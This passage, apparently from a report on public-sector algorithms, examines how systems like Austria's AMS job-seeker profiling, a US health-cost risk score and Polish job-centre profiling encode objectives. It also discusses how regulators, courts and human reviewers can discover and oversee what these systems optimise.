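| 0.7 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 64 | 36 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 124 | 176 | 70 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 stops the payments of 200 more people, 140 of whom were receiving the right amount. The model and everyone's scores stay the same. If stopping a correct payment has a cost of 1 and missing an incorrect one has a cost of 4, the lower threshold is better, with a total cost of 456 against 556. If both errors have a cost of 1, the higher threshold is better, with a total of 166 against 246. We can't determine which pair of costs is right by measuring the model's accuracy, and a tenant with no savings would probably choose different costs from an auditor.

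The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities, and giving overpayments extra weight in training inflates them. It also assumes that each type of mistake does the same harm to everyone and that the agency can act on every claim above the threshold. An agency with enough staff to check 100 files may set the threshold at the hundredth-highest score. The staffing budget then determines the threshold, and with it how much weight a missed overpayment implicitly gets.

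### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), made many of these choices in a real system, and critics, regulators and courts argued over them for years. The law requires the AMS to match job seekers with jobs as fully, economically and sustainably as possible, and to see that groups at particular risk of unemployment get suitable support. In October 2018 it announced a system, later known as AMAS, to help its advisers decide what support each job seeker should get.

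A contractor, Synthesis, built the models. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs them from official documents. The system predicted each person's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months (the short-term prediction) and at least 180 days within two years (the long-term prediction). People with a short-term chance above 66 per cent went into group A, those with a long-term chance below 25 per cent went into group C, and everyone else went into group B. Synthesis needed 96 models to cover people with different kinds of records and different lengths of unemployment.

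The AMS planned to give group B the most support. It said that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of people in groups A and C. People in A would probably find work anyway, and the AMS planned to refer people in C to an outside organisation for cheaper help. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in C could still use 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not the expensive specialised training.

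The threshold formula fits the boundary between A and B quite well. People below that boundary have a more than 34 per cent chance of *not* finding work. Offering support from that point implies that failing to help someone who needs it is about twice as bad as helping someone who does not. But the formula cannot explain the boundary between B and C, where people with even worse prospects start to receive less. That boundary depends on a belief about how much training helps them. Both predictions estimated whether a person would find work, not how much a course would change their chances. The scores were therefore no evidence for the AMS's belief about its courses, though that belief may have been right.

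It is also unclear who made some of the choices and why. Synthesis wrote that the AMS had picked the periods of seven months and two years but gave no reason, and the Austrian Ombudsman Board criticised the omission. Synthesis at first said the thresholds came from a statistical procedure that maximised the sum of the model's accuracy rates for people who found work and for people who did not. The AMS later told the Ombud for Equal Treatment that it had set the thresholds so that misclassified people would tend to end up in group B, where they would keep their support. That is a value judgment, and a fairly generous one, but the original documentation presented the choice as a statistical one. Allhutter and colleagues found that the purpose changed too. The initial aim was to support more job seekers on a flat budget, but the ministry later expected savings.

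The objection that drew most attention concerned gender. In the published example model, being a woman lowered the score by 0.14, and care duties counted only for women. The head of the AMS replied that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. That may well be true as a prediction, but it does not settle what the AMS should do. A lower score could help a woman by moving her from A to B, or harm her by moving her from B to C. Allhutter and colleagues worried mainly about the second case. People who already faced discrimination would receive less help and so find less work, which would produce new data that appeared to confirm the prediction. They also objected that the model attributed unemployment mostly to the job seeker. The AMS was allowed to collect data on how employers recruit, but did not use any in the system.

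Achterhold and colleagues later tested a simplified version of the model, using published coefficients, on 678 job seekers under 25 from Vienna. It misclassified about a third of them. Half of those it placed in the high-chance group did not find work within the period, and it placed only 15 per cent of those who did find work in that group. One kind of error makes the agency pay for support that a person did not need, while the other denies support to a job seeker who needed it. In this sample, women were more likely than men to be wrongly placed in the high-chance group, which is nearly the opposite of what people had predicted in the public debate.

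The test is limited because advisers had already been supporting some of these people, which may have changed who found work. The AMS had also said that people under 25 would get full support whatever their group, so the results are better evidence about the model than about what would have happened to them.

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the AMS could show a legal basis for it. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, reasoning that advisers made the final decision. Three years later, the Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that ruling. Following the SCHUFA judgment, it held that the score is an automated decision if it largely determines a person's group, even when an adviser makes the final decision. The lower court had not established how much the score counted,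 so it had to re-examine that question.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS again. PPC Land reports that the court relied on the advisers' training, their power and sometimes duty to depart from the score, and the interview before every assessment. Offices were also to monitor how often advisers changed the score, to catch anyone who routinely accepted it. But the system had only ever run as a pilot, so the court was judging instructions and safeguards more than settled practice. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, which left the authority only an extraordinary one.

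Although the AMS won, its head, Johannes Kopf, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the service would not revive the project, which was worth around €2.5 million, because the ban had forced it to delete almost everything. The outcome of the five years of litigation depended on the legal basis and on the advisers' freedom to disagree with a score, so the courts did not have to decide whether people with the worst prospects should get less training.

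### When cost stands in for need

The best-known case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such product, typical of an approach that affects millions of patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

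The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system used that prediction to measure how much care the patient needed. Sick people generally cost more, but unequal access to care means that the United States spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. If two people have the same illnesses and one has seen a doctor half as often, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will rank the one with fewer visits as healthier.

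Correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The proxy had excluded more than half of the Black patients the programme should have identified, according to the journal's summary of the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The increase is an estimate, not a result from a reformed programme. It is still large, given that cost had looked like a good proxy by some measures of predictive accuracy.

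Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with a second measure, the patients' actual health. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have exposed it, because the cost predictions could be fairly accurate.

### "Against Predictive Optimization"

Some computer scientists doubt that better proxies and thresholds would be enough. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2024) uses the term "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning produces a rule for predicting a future outcome for an individual, and an institution bases its decision on the prediction. The Austrian system is one example, as are tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents to find such systems. They argue that these systems tend to "fail on [their] own terms"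 because developers sell them as accurate, fair and efficient, and they often turn out to be none of these.

Their case rests on seven criticisms. The most basic is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with the AMS boundary between groups B and C. Three others concern accuracy: agencies often cannot measure the outcome they care about, the people in the training data differ from the people the system later scores, and life outcomes are hard to predict by any method. They also argue that technical adjustments cannot fix a system that works worse for some groups than for others, and that public bodies must let people contest decisions, which uses up much of the money saved by automation if done properly. Finally, people change their behaviour once they learn what the system rewards.

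Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify how it avoids these flaws. That moves the burden of proof from the tenant or job seeker to the agency. They turned the criticisms into a rubric of 27 questions, which *AI cannot predict the future* offers to campaigners who want to challenge a system and developers who want to check their own. All four also contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the observation that developers design many of these systems to solve prediction problems. An employment service, however, needs to know what will happen if it intervenes.

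An agency without a model still has to choose who gets the expensive course, and whoever decides is also pursuing an objective, which may be to help the neediest, to meet a placement target or to reward people who seem keen. The Austrian Federal Administrative Court said in its first ruling that every assessment of a person's job prospects involves weighting by whoever makes it. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof summarised that ruling before annulling it on other grounds. An adviser who quietly marks women down leaves no coefficient, like the model's −0.14, for journalists to find. If advisers may depart from the algorithm as they please, the policy owner has no control over which objective the service pursues, as Tschiatschek and colleagues note, and that should worry anyone who thinks elected governments ought to decide it.

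An explicit objective is also easier to repair. Once Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that cost was the wrong target, a developer could train a model on a different one, whereas retraining several hundred advisers takes years and may not work. Technical fixes can also reduce unequal errors. When Achterhold and colleagues adjusted the Austrian predictions to even out the errors between women and men, the average gap in error rates fell from 0.19 to 0.01. But the share of people in the model's high-chance group who actually found work also fell, from 50 to 38 per cent, so more of the people it excluded from support would have needed it.

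This reply works better against an agency that wants to leave everything to professional judgment than against one that would use a simple written rule, such as offering help to everyone after six months without work. Such a rule is also explicit, and a job seeker can read it without knowing statistics. Achterhold and colleagues cite a study of the Flemish employment service in which a statistical model was more accurate than a simple rule, but more likely to wrongly label people from disadvantaged groups as high-risk. An agency that compares its model only with unaided caseworkers leaves out the written rule, which is the cheapest alternative.

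Writing an objective into software also does not guarantee that outsiders can read it. The AMS at first released neither its data nor a detailed description of its model. It later published a regression, but this was a simplified stand-in for the procedure it actually used. Critics could see that being a woman lowered the score by 0.14, but they never learned why the AMS had chosen seven months and two years.

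## How overseers can find out what a system optimises

Critics of the Austrian model could work from a published regression, but most overseers have less information. In the housing agency, the caseworker sees a score and a queue, the manager sees weekly totals, and neither has a document stating that the software predicts overpayments. Before they can challenge the objective, someone has to find out what it is. The evidence may be in the supplier's files, in the system's past decisions, or in material that only a court can force the agency to release.

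### What the documents record

The most useful document should eventually be the technical file that the AI Act requires for every high-risk system. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires it to include the key design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The provider must also explain why its performance measures are appropriate. An honest provider of the housing software would state that the model predicts whether a check would find an overpayment, and give a reason for that choice.

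Even a complete file would leave out part of the objective. Annex IV requires the provider to describe trade-offs only in the technical solutions it adopted to comply with the Act, such as giving up some accuracy to make the system more robust. The provider doesn't have to state how many tenants may wrongly lose a payment for each extra overpayment caught. After the provider wrote the file, the agency may also have chosen the threshold of 70 and decided to stop payments on that basis.

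Few people will see the file. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 11*, the file is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify some products before sale. Smaller firms may fill in a simplified form. The provider of a benefits system normally assesses its own compliance, so perhaps nobody outside the company will read the file unless an authority asks for it. *Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the file available to authorities for ten years. Like the rules on human oversight, this duty does not apply yet.

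The agency that buys the system receives instructions for use instead. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires these to cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, known risks and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups. It does not explicitly require the provider to tell the agency what the system optimises. A provider could describe the purpose as "supporting correct payment of the housing allowance", which is the policy goal and reveals almost nothing about the model. The accuracy figure is more useful, because the provider must have compared the predictions with some recorded outcome to calculate it. An official who asks which outcome was used may learn the target variable. An agency that develops its own system is the provider and already has the file.

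Under *Article 77* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation they need for their work. Since the 2026 amendments, they have to request it through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the documents don't settle whether someone has broken the law, these bodies can ask for technical tests of the system. They must respect confidentiality, so an equality body that discovered the missing underpayments could not simply pass the file to a tenants' association.

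Everyone else depends on public registers. Public authorities will have to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, which the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as publicly available, apart from certain security-related systems. According to ai-act-law.eu, systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section with shorter entries. These omit, among other things, the description of how the system works, so even the few authorities with access won't find it there.

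The Dutch government runs a register of algorithms used across the public sector. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. Members of parliament complained that it was filling too slowly, and ministries promised to add their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. The Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, the social affairs ministry, reported that the SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit, had published every high-risk or "impactful" algorithm that it knew of. The tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms but dealt with only 39. A ministerial letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, mentions encouraging public bodies to use the register while the government studies whether to strengthen the legal duty of transparency.

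The number of entries is a poor measure of their quality, and the government has asked its own audit service to check the quality. Someone also needs the power to act on what they learn from an entry. Segeren (2024), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, studied two Dutch benefits agencies and found that the department coordinating oversight of algorithms had no formal powers and relied on informal methods.

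The British equivalent, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, is a template that central government departments must complete for tools with a significant influence on decisions affecting the public. It has fields for the model's task, inputs and outputs, and for the alternatives the department considered. A department that completed it carefully would disclose the target variable. The register held only 33 records in January 2025, though the number had more than tripled by November. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, counts over 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion. Many of those contracts may be for tools that don't need a record, so the gap doesn't show how many departments are breaking the rule, and a reader of the register can't tell which records are missing.

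### Why an explanation of one case is not enough

A caseworker may have no access to any of these documents but still see an explanation next to the score. A widely used method, SHAP, divides a score into a baseline and a contribution from each feature of the case. The cleaner's score might break down like this:

83 = 30 (baseline) + 28 (three employers) + 17 (hours that vary) + 8 (recent change of address)

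This breakdown helps caseworkers find errors in the output. If the cleaner has not moved house, the caseworker can tell that 8 of the points came from a bad record. But the points measure whatever the model predicts, and the breakdown does not show what that is. If the supplier had trained the model to predict underpayments as well as overpayments, the breakdown could be exactly the same, because having several employers and varying hours makes both more likely. The breakdown also does not explain why payments stop at 70 points, or why they stop at all when an official could telephone.

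Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish four things that an explanation might cover. In the housing agency they would be the following:

- **The prediction:** why the cleaner scored 83.
- **The recommendation:** why a score of 83 stops the payment.
- **The human decision:** how caseworkers use the score, what else they know about a tenant, and when they depart from the recommendation.
- **The social effect:** what happens to tenants as a whole, such as whether more of them receive the right amount or fall behind with the rent.

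Standard methods such as SHAP explain predictions and recommendations. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that policy owners and caseworkers also need to understand human decisions and social effects. They suggest showing caseworkers examples of cases where the policy owner would want them to depart from the algorithm, and showing policy owners forecasts of how different groups would fare. Those forecasts are difficult and uncertain, and an agency that has never recorded underpayments could not make a good one. A simpler improvement would be a note above every score: "This number estimates the chance that a check would find an overpayment. It does not estimate underpayments."

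Caseworkers often have little means of working out why a system produced an output. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Making*, writes that many Australian government systems do not record the rules and data behind their outputs. Vendors' confidentiality terms often keep others from examining the software. A plausible explanation can also do harm. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct.

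### Working backwards from decisions

Someone who can't see inside a system may still be able to infer its objective from who gets what. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for programmes that rank people for a benefit. A programme might put a group first because its members gain more from the benefit, or because the policy values their welfare more highly. The ranking alone can't distinguish these reasons, so the three economists also estimate how much each household gains. They write the value of helping household *i*, as the policy implicitly sees it, roughly as

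value = w(xᵢ) × (b₁Δ₁ᵢ + b₂Δ₂ᵢ + … + a)

Here xᵢ is the household's characteristics, such as income, and w is the *welfare weight* for such households under the policy. Each Δ is the programme's effect on one outcome, such as child health, and b is the value of that outcome under the policy. The term a is the value of providing the benefit regardless of its effects. The first step is to estimate the effects, ideally from a randomised trial. The second is to find the weights that make the observed ranking most likely, allowing for some error.

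Suppose an employment service has a limited number of places on a course. The course raises the chance of finding work by 10 percentage points for people who have been unemployed for years, and by 4 points for recent graduates. If the service puts the graduates first, it is treating a job for a graduate as at least 2.5 times as valuable as a job for someone long-term unemployed. If it puts the long-term unemployed first, we learn much less, because it may favour them, treat everyone equally, or even value a graduate's job twice as highly, since 2 × 4 is still less than 10.

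More varied cases narrow the range of possible weights. Suppose some graduates gain more than others because they live near the college, which the service does not value directly. If the service ranks graduates who would gain 15 points above long-term unemployed people who would gain 10, and ranks graduates who would gain 8 points below them, its weight on a graduate's job must be between 0.67 and 1.25 times its weight on a job for someone long-term unemployed. The full method therefore needs at least one characteristic that changes how much people benefit but is not directly valued by the policy.

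Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. Its effects were unusually easy to measure because the government had randomly chosen which villages would join first. The programme's poverty score ranked indigenous households about 60 per cent higher, according to the economists' own summary in VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026). Indigenous households also gained much more from the money. Once the economists allowed for this, the implied weight on indigenous households' welfare was about 17 per cent lower than on other households', despite their higher ranking.

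The policy documents had emphasised children's health and education as well as poverty. In the estimates, effects on health and schooling made up less than 1 per cent of the programme's implied value. Consumption made up about 45 per cent, and providing the transfer itself made up the rest. The estimates for health and schooling were imprecise, and where parents choose how to use the money, the method measures only how far the policy's values differ from theirs. The result therefore does not prove that the government was indifferent to children's health, but an overseer could reasonably ask why the ranking reflected two of the stated goals so little.

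The method may be most useful when an agency updates a formula, since the agency could easily present a change in priorities as technical maintenance. Mexico revised its poverty score in 2003 to give older and smaller households higher priority. Björkegren and colleagues found that the new score also implied slightly more weight on indigenous households than on others, and less extra weight on poor households.

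The results depend on which preferences the analyst includes. If a programme is racially biased and the analyst leaves out race, the bias may show up as a preference about income. The results also describe the values *implied* by a ranking, which nobody may have intended if the policymaker was wrong about who would benefit. Different objectives can also produce nearly the same decisions. Tschiatschek and colleagues found that switching between quite different weights on two fairness aims changed at most 1 per cent of decisions. An overseer can therefore use the method to rule out some objectives, but rarely to prove that only one is possible.

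VoxDev says that civil society groups can do such a "value audit" without permission from policymakers. They still need the programme's allocations and estimates of its effects, and few benefit agencies have run a trial like Mexico's. The housing agency would learn more from a simpler investigation. Staff could check a random sample of claims, including ones the software had not flagged, and record both overpayments and underpayments. If underpayments were common among tenants with low scores, the agency would know that its model had been missing them.

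### What courts and campaigners have forced into the open

The Dutch state used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from several public bodies and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups challenged the legislation behind it, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, even to the court. The state described SyRI as a fairly simple decision tree, but the judges could not verify that. They held that the legislation did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough to justify its intrusion into private life.

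The ruling gave governments a strong reason to explain their systems, but it did not reveal what SyRI had been optimising. A judge can strike down a system for being secret, and the public may still never learn its objective.

Individuals gained a stronger claim to information in February 2025, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the applicant asked how the company had reached its assessment, it invoked trade secrecy. The Court held that people subject to automated decisions under the GDPR are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The company could show how far different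 personal data would have changed the result.

A business that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule. This helps people contest a score, but it helps much less if they want to discover the system's objective. The housing agency might satisfy the Court by telling the cleaner that the score would have been 55 with one employer. The cleaner's lawyer could argue that the "principles" must include what the score predicts, because the number makes no sense otherwise. The Court did not have to decide that point.

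Freedom of information law has sometimes given outsiders access to a model's source code. In November 2023 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of two old versions of a model that the CNAF, the national family benefits fund, used to select households for checks. The variables that raised a household's score included a low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighbourhood and spending a large share of income on rent. Outsiders could now calculate how the score would change for different households, which an explanation of a single case would not have allowed. To learn why the CNAF had chosen the model's target, they still needed documents about how the fund had trained the model and what it hoped to achieve. The CNAF withheld the version then in use, arguing that disclosure would help people avoid detection.

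### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The Dutch state had made the same argument about SyRI, that people who know the indicators can change their behaviour to escape attention. There is good evidence that this can happen. Colombia used a poverty score, based on household interviews, to decide who qualified for social programmes. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that scores suddenly began to cluster just below the eligibility threshold when local officials received the formula and could work out which answers would make a household eligible.

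In the Colombian case, the formula and threshold were known and the answers were easy to falsify. Many of the French variables are harder to manipulate. A family can't easily leave a poor neighbourhood to lower its score, and tax records may expose a false statement about income. Other indicators are easier to manipulate, such as the date on which a claimant reports a change, and an agency may have good reason to keep those confidential. It can also check some claims at random, so that nobody can rely on a low score to avoid a check.

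The objection is much weaker against disclosing the objective. A dishonest tenant who learns that the housing agency predicts overpayments and ignores underpayments still doesn't know how to get a lower score. Publishing the share of payments stopped wrongly, or the reasons for stopping payments before a check, would not help the tenant cheat either. The threshold is a harder case. The number 70 is of little use to someone who can't calculate their own score, but a cheat who also has the formula can work out exactly how much to change.

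The fear of gaming also can't justify hiding everything from everyone. Auditors can examine the formula in confidence, as a court can examine a trade secret. Colombia's experience is a reason for caution in giving the formula to caseworkers, since some may want to help a neighbour or win votes. But caseworkers can know what the score predicts and what it leaves out without seeing the formula.

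## What an overseer needs, and how well people do the job

A caseworker can know exactly what a score predicts and still be a poor check on it, for example because forty more files may be waiting or a manager complains about every override. Psychologists have studied people who supervise machines for decades, mostly by testing whether they notice a wrong output, and the results are discouraging. In some experiments, people also took on a system's priorities without realising it, which probably makes them less likely to question its objective.

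### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can do this reliably only with enough power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Someone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so they reduce the four conditions to moral responsibility and fitting intentions. Each of the four is a matter of degree and can fail while the other three hold.

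An overseer needs the power to intervene. Ofqual's advisory group lacked this power because it could not change how the regulator applied the exam algorithm. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. How much power an overseer needs depends on the setting. A factory robot needs a stop button, but the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier.

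In the Basque Country, police and later judges have used a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. The tool only advises them, but according to the EDPS, many of them had too little training to interpret its output and were unsure how to use the scores in their decisions.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and follow through with it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, who was there to take over, was watching a television show on a phone. They also found that Uber's system did too little to prevent such distraction. Sterz and colleagues would agree that this is partly a problem of job design. Hiring a more conscientious person won't solve it if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot stay focused.

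Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme had, in theory, the power and understanding to reject a mistaken debt notice. But managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees passed notices on without properly reviewing them. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions. Sterz and colleagues give a worse example, in which a racist oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

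Whether an intention is "fitting" depends on how the role is defined. If the housing agency tells its caseworkers that their job is to protect public money, a caseworker who looks for overpayments has fitting intentions, while one who spends an afternoon helping an underpaid tenant arguably does not. The knowledge condition has the same limit, because the overseer needs to know only enough to achieve the aims of the job. A caseworker could therefore meet all four conditions for years without asking why the agency predicts overpayments.

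### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

No caseworker can see a pattern that appears only across thousands of files, however well the agency designs the job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight among several groups. Its framework came out of a week-long seminar in Germany in the summer of 2025, where specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law tried to agree on what effective oversight is.

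They call the work that the AI system does or assists the *task layer*. Above it is an *oversight layer*, which they usually split into three:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, or a caseworker releases the cleaner's rent money.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns over days or weeks. A developer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. In the housing agency, an analyst could break down the queue by type of employment.
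- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer may use patient reports to order a model's retraining.

People in all three layers monitor the system, compare what they see with the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, and intervene. They can also pass information to one another, so the caseworker who notices all those irregular hours can send the question on if the agency has appointed someone to receive it.

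Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of "harms arising from the system operations". Overseers can achieve this by taking over when the system fails or by catching its errors. The most demanding form, which they call synergy, requires people and AI together to do better than either would alone. This standard is much better than counting how many decisions a person signed off, because it depends on what happens to the people affected.

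It also takes the goal of the task as given. In the worked example, the goal is to find bleeding in a brain scan, which nobody would dispute. The goal is harder to take as given for the housing allowance. An underpaid tenant with a low score never reaches the queue, and might have been underpaid before the agency bought any software, so it is doubtful whether that harm "arises" from the system. Results could look good at all three layers, with fewer wrongly stopped payments and no breaches of the law, while the underpaid tenants stayed underpaid.

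The framework does let systemic overseers change the task itself if that brings it closer to the goals of oversight, so an agency that listed underpayment among the harms to prevent could end up changing what its model predicts. Gaube and colleagues also supply a template in which an organisation writes down the primary goals of the task and the purpose of overseeing it. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where it helped them find unclear responsibilities. The template could also prompt debate about the goals if the agency includes people who disagree with them.

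### What the experiments found

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk-assessment tools used in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty documents restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 required human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, so the proportions describe this collection rather than all the world's policies.

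Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies nevertheless make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt while shifting the blame for any harm onto frontline staff.

Evidence about people's abilities comes from both laboratory and field studies. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode a risk assessment, usually to detain someone it had recommended for release, and they were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not help in both places, because the London officers accepted bad advice while the American judges rejected advice that may have been good.

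Simple arithmetic shows how review can make things worse. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 errors, which is good going, but also reverses one in ten of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 40 old errors and adds 90 new ones, so 130 people now get the wrong decision. Let e be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, h the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

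e × h > (1 − e) × f.

With these figures, f would have to be below 6.7 per cent. If the system got only 20 cases in 1,000 wrong, f would have to be below 1.2 per cent, so the reviewer's job gets harder as the system gets more accurate. The reviewer in the example overrides 15 per cent of decisions, which an inspector looking only at that figure might mistake for healthy independence.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people had been better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI had been better. These results could somewhat reassure an agency deciding whether to give its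 caseworkers a tool, but would worry one relying on caseworkers to correct a tool. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, which probably makes it even harder for a reviewer to add accuracy.

One reason for poor review is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough independent scrutiny. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, when someone follows the machine despite contrary evidence. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers got about 80 per cent right when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience reduced this effect but did not remove it, as the most experienced readers still fell from 82 to about 46 per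 cent.

Officials may not trust a computer more than they trust a colleague, though. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, they followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result but also found *selective adherence*, meaning that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

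The selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had just made officials unusually alert to the danger. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, so the evidence for selective adherence is weaker for officials than for the wider public. If the explanation is right, it is encouraging because it means officials can learn to resist the effect, though it isn't clear how long the lesson lasts.

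In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers can tell a fair AI system from an unfair one. It had 1,400 professionals make hiring or lending decisions. Some worked without AI, while others received recommendations either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. The researchers also held interviews and workshops, which makes the study more useful than a purely online test of students.

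The Commission's study supports Green. If reviewers follow both systems equally, the fairness of the result depends mostly on which system their employer bought. The reviewers had no say in that choice, and they judged cases partly by what they thought the employer wanted.

Advice can also change which considerations a person thinks about. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions that Green cites, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score, and did not notice the change. A judge might reject a particular score and still think more about whether the defendant is dangerous and less about what punishment the offence deserves. In the housing agency, a caseworker could search carefully for undeclared income, override the cleaner's score of 83, and never think to check whether the cleaner was getting too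 little.

### Why Polish job centres rarely changed the result

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The second profile gave access to the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs. People in the third profile had the hardest problems and, in practice, got little help. The software used 24 items. Eight, including age and gender, came from the person's registration, and the caseworker filled in the other 16 during an interview by choosing answers from a menu. The software then added up points and recommended a profile, which the caseworker could accept or change.

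Caseworkers hardly ever changed the system's result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a 2019 article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, cites early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Other figures also show a rate below 4 per cent.

A low override rate does not prove that oversight is bad, since a very accurate system would need few corrections. This made it hard for auditors of VioGén, a Spanish police system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, to interpret their finding that officers followed it in 95 per cent of cases. There is more evidence from Poland, where a government evaluation found that 44 per cent of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. It is hard to believe that offices with such a low opinion of the system agreed with it in 96 per cent of cases because they thought it was right.

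Niklas gives lack of time as the main reason, along with fear of what supervisors would do if someone later questioned the decision. The EDPS adds poor training and a lack of clear rules on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Caseworkers had to justify a profile only if it differed from the software's recommendation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, so they could not easily correct a rushed review.

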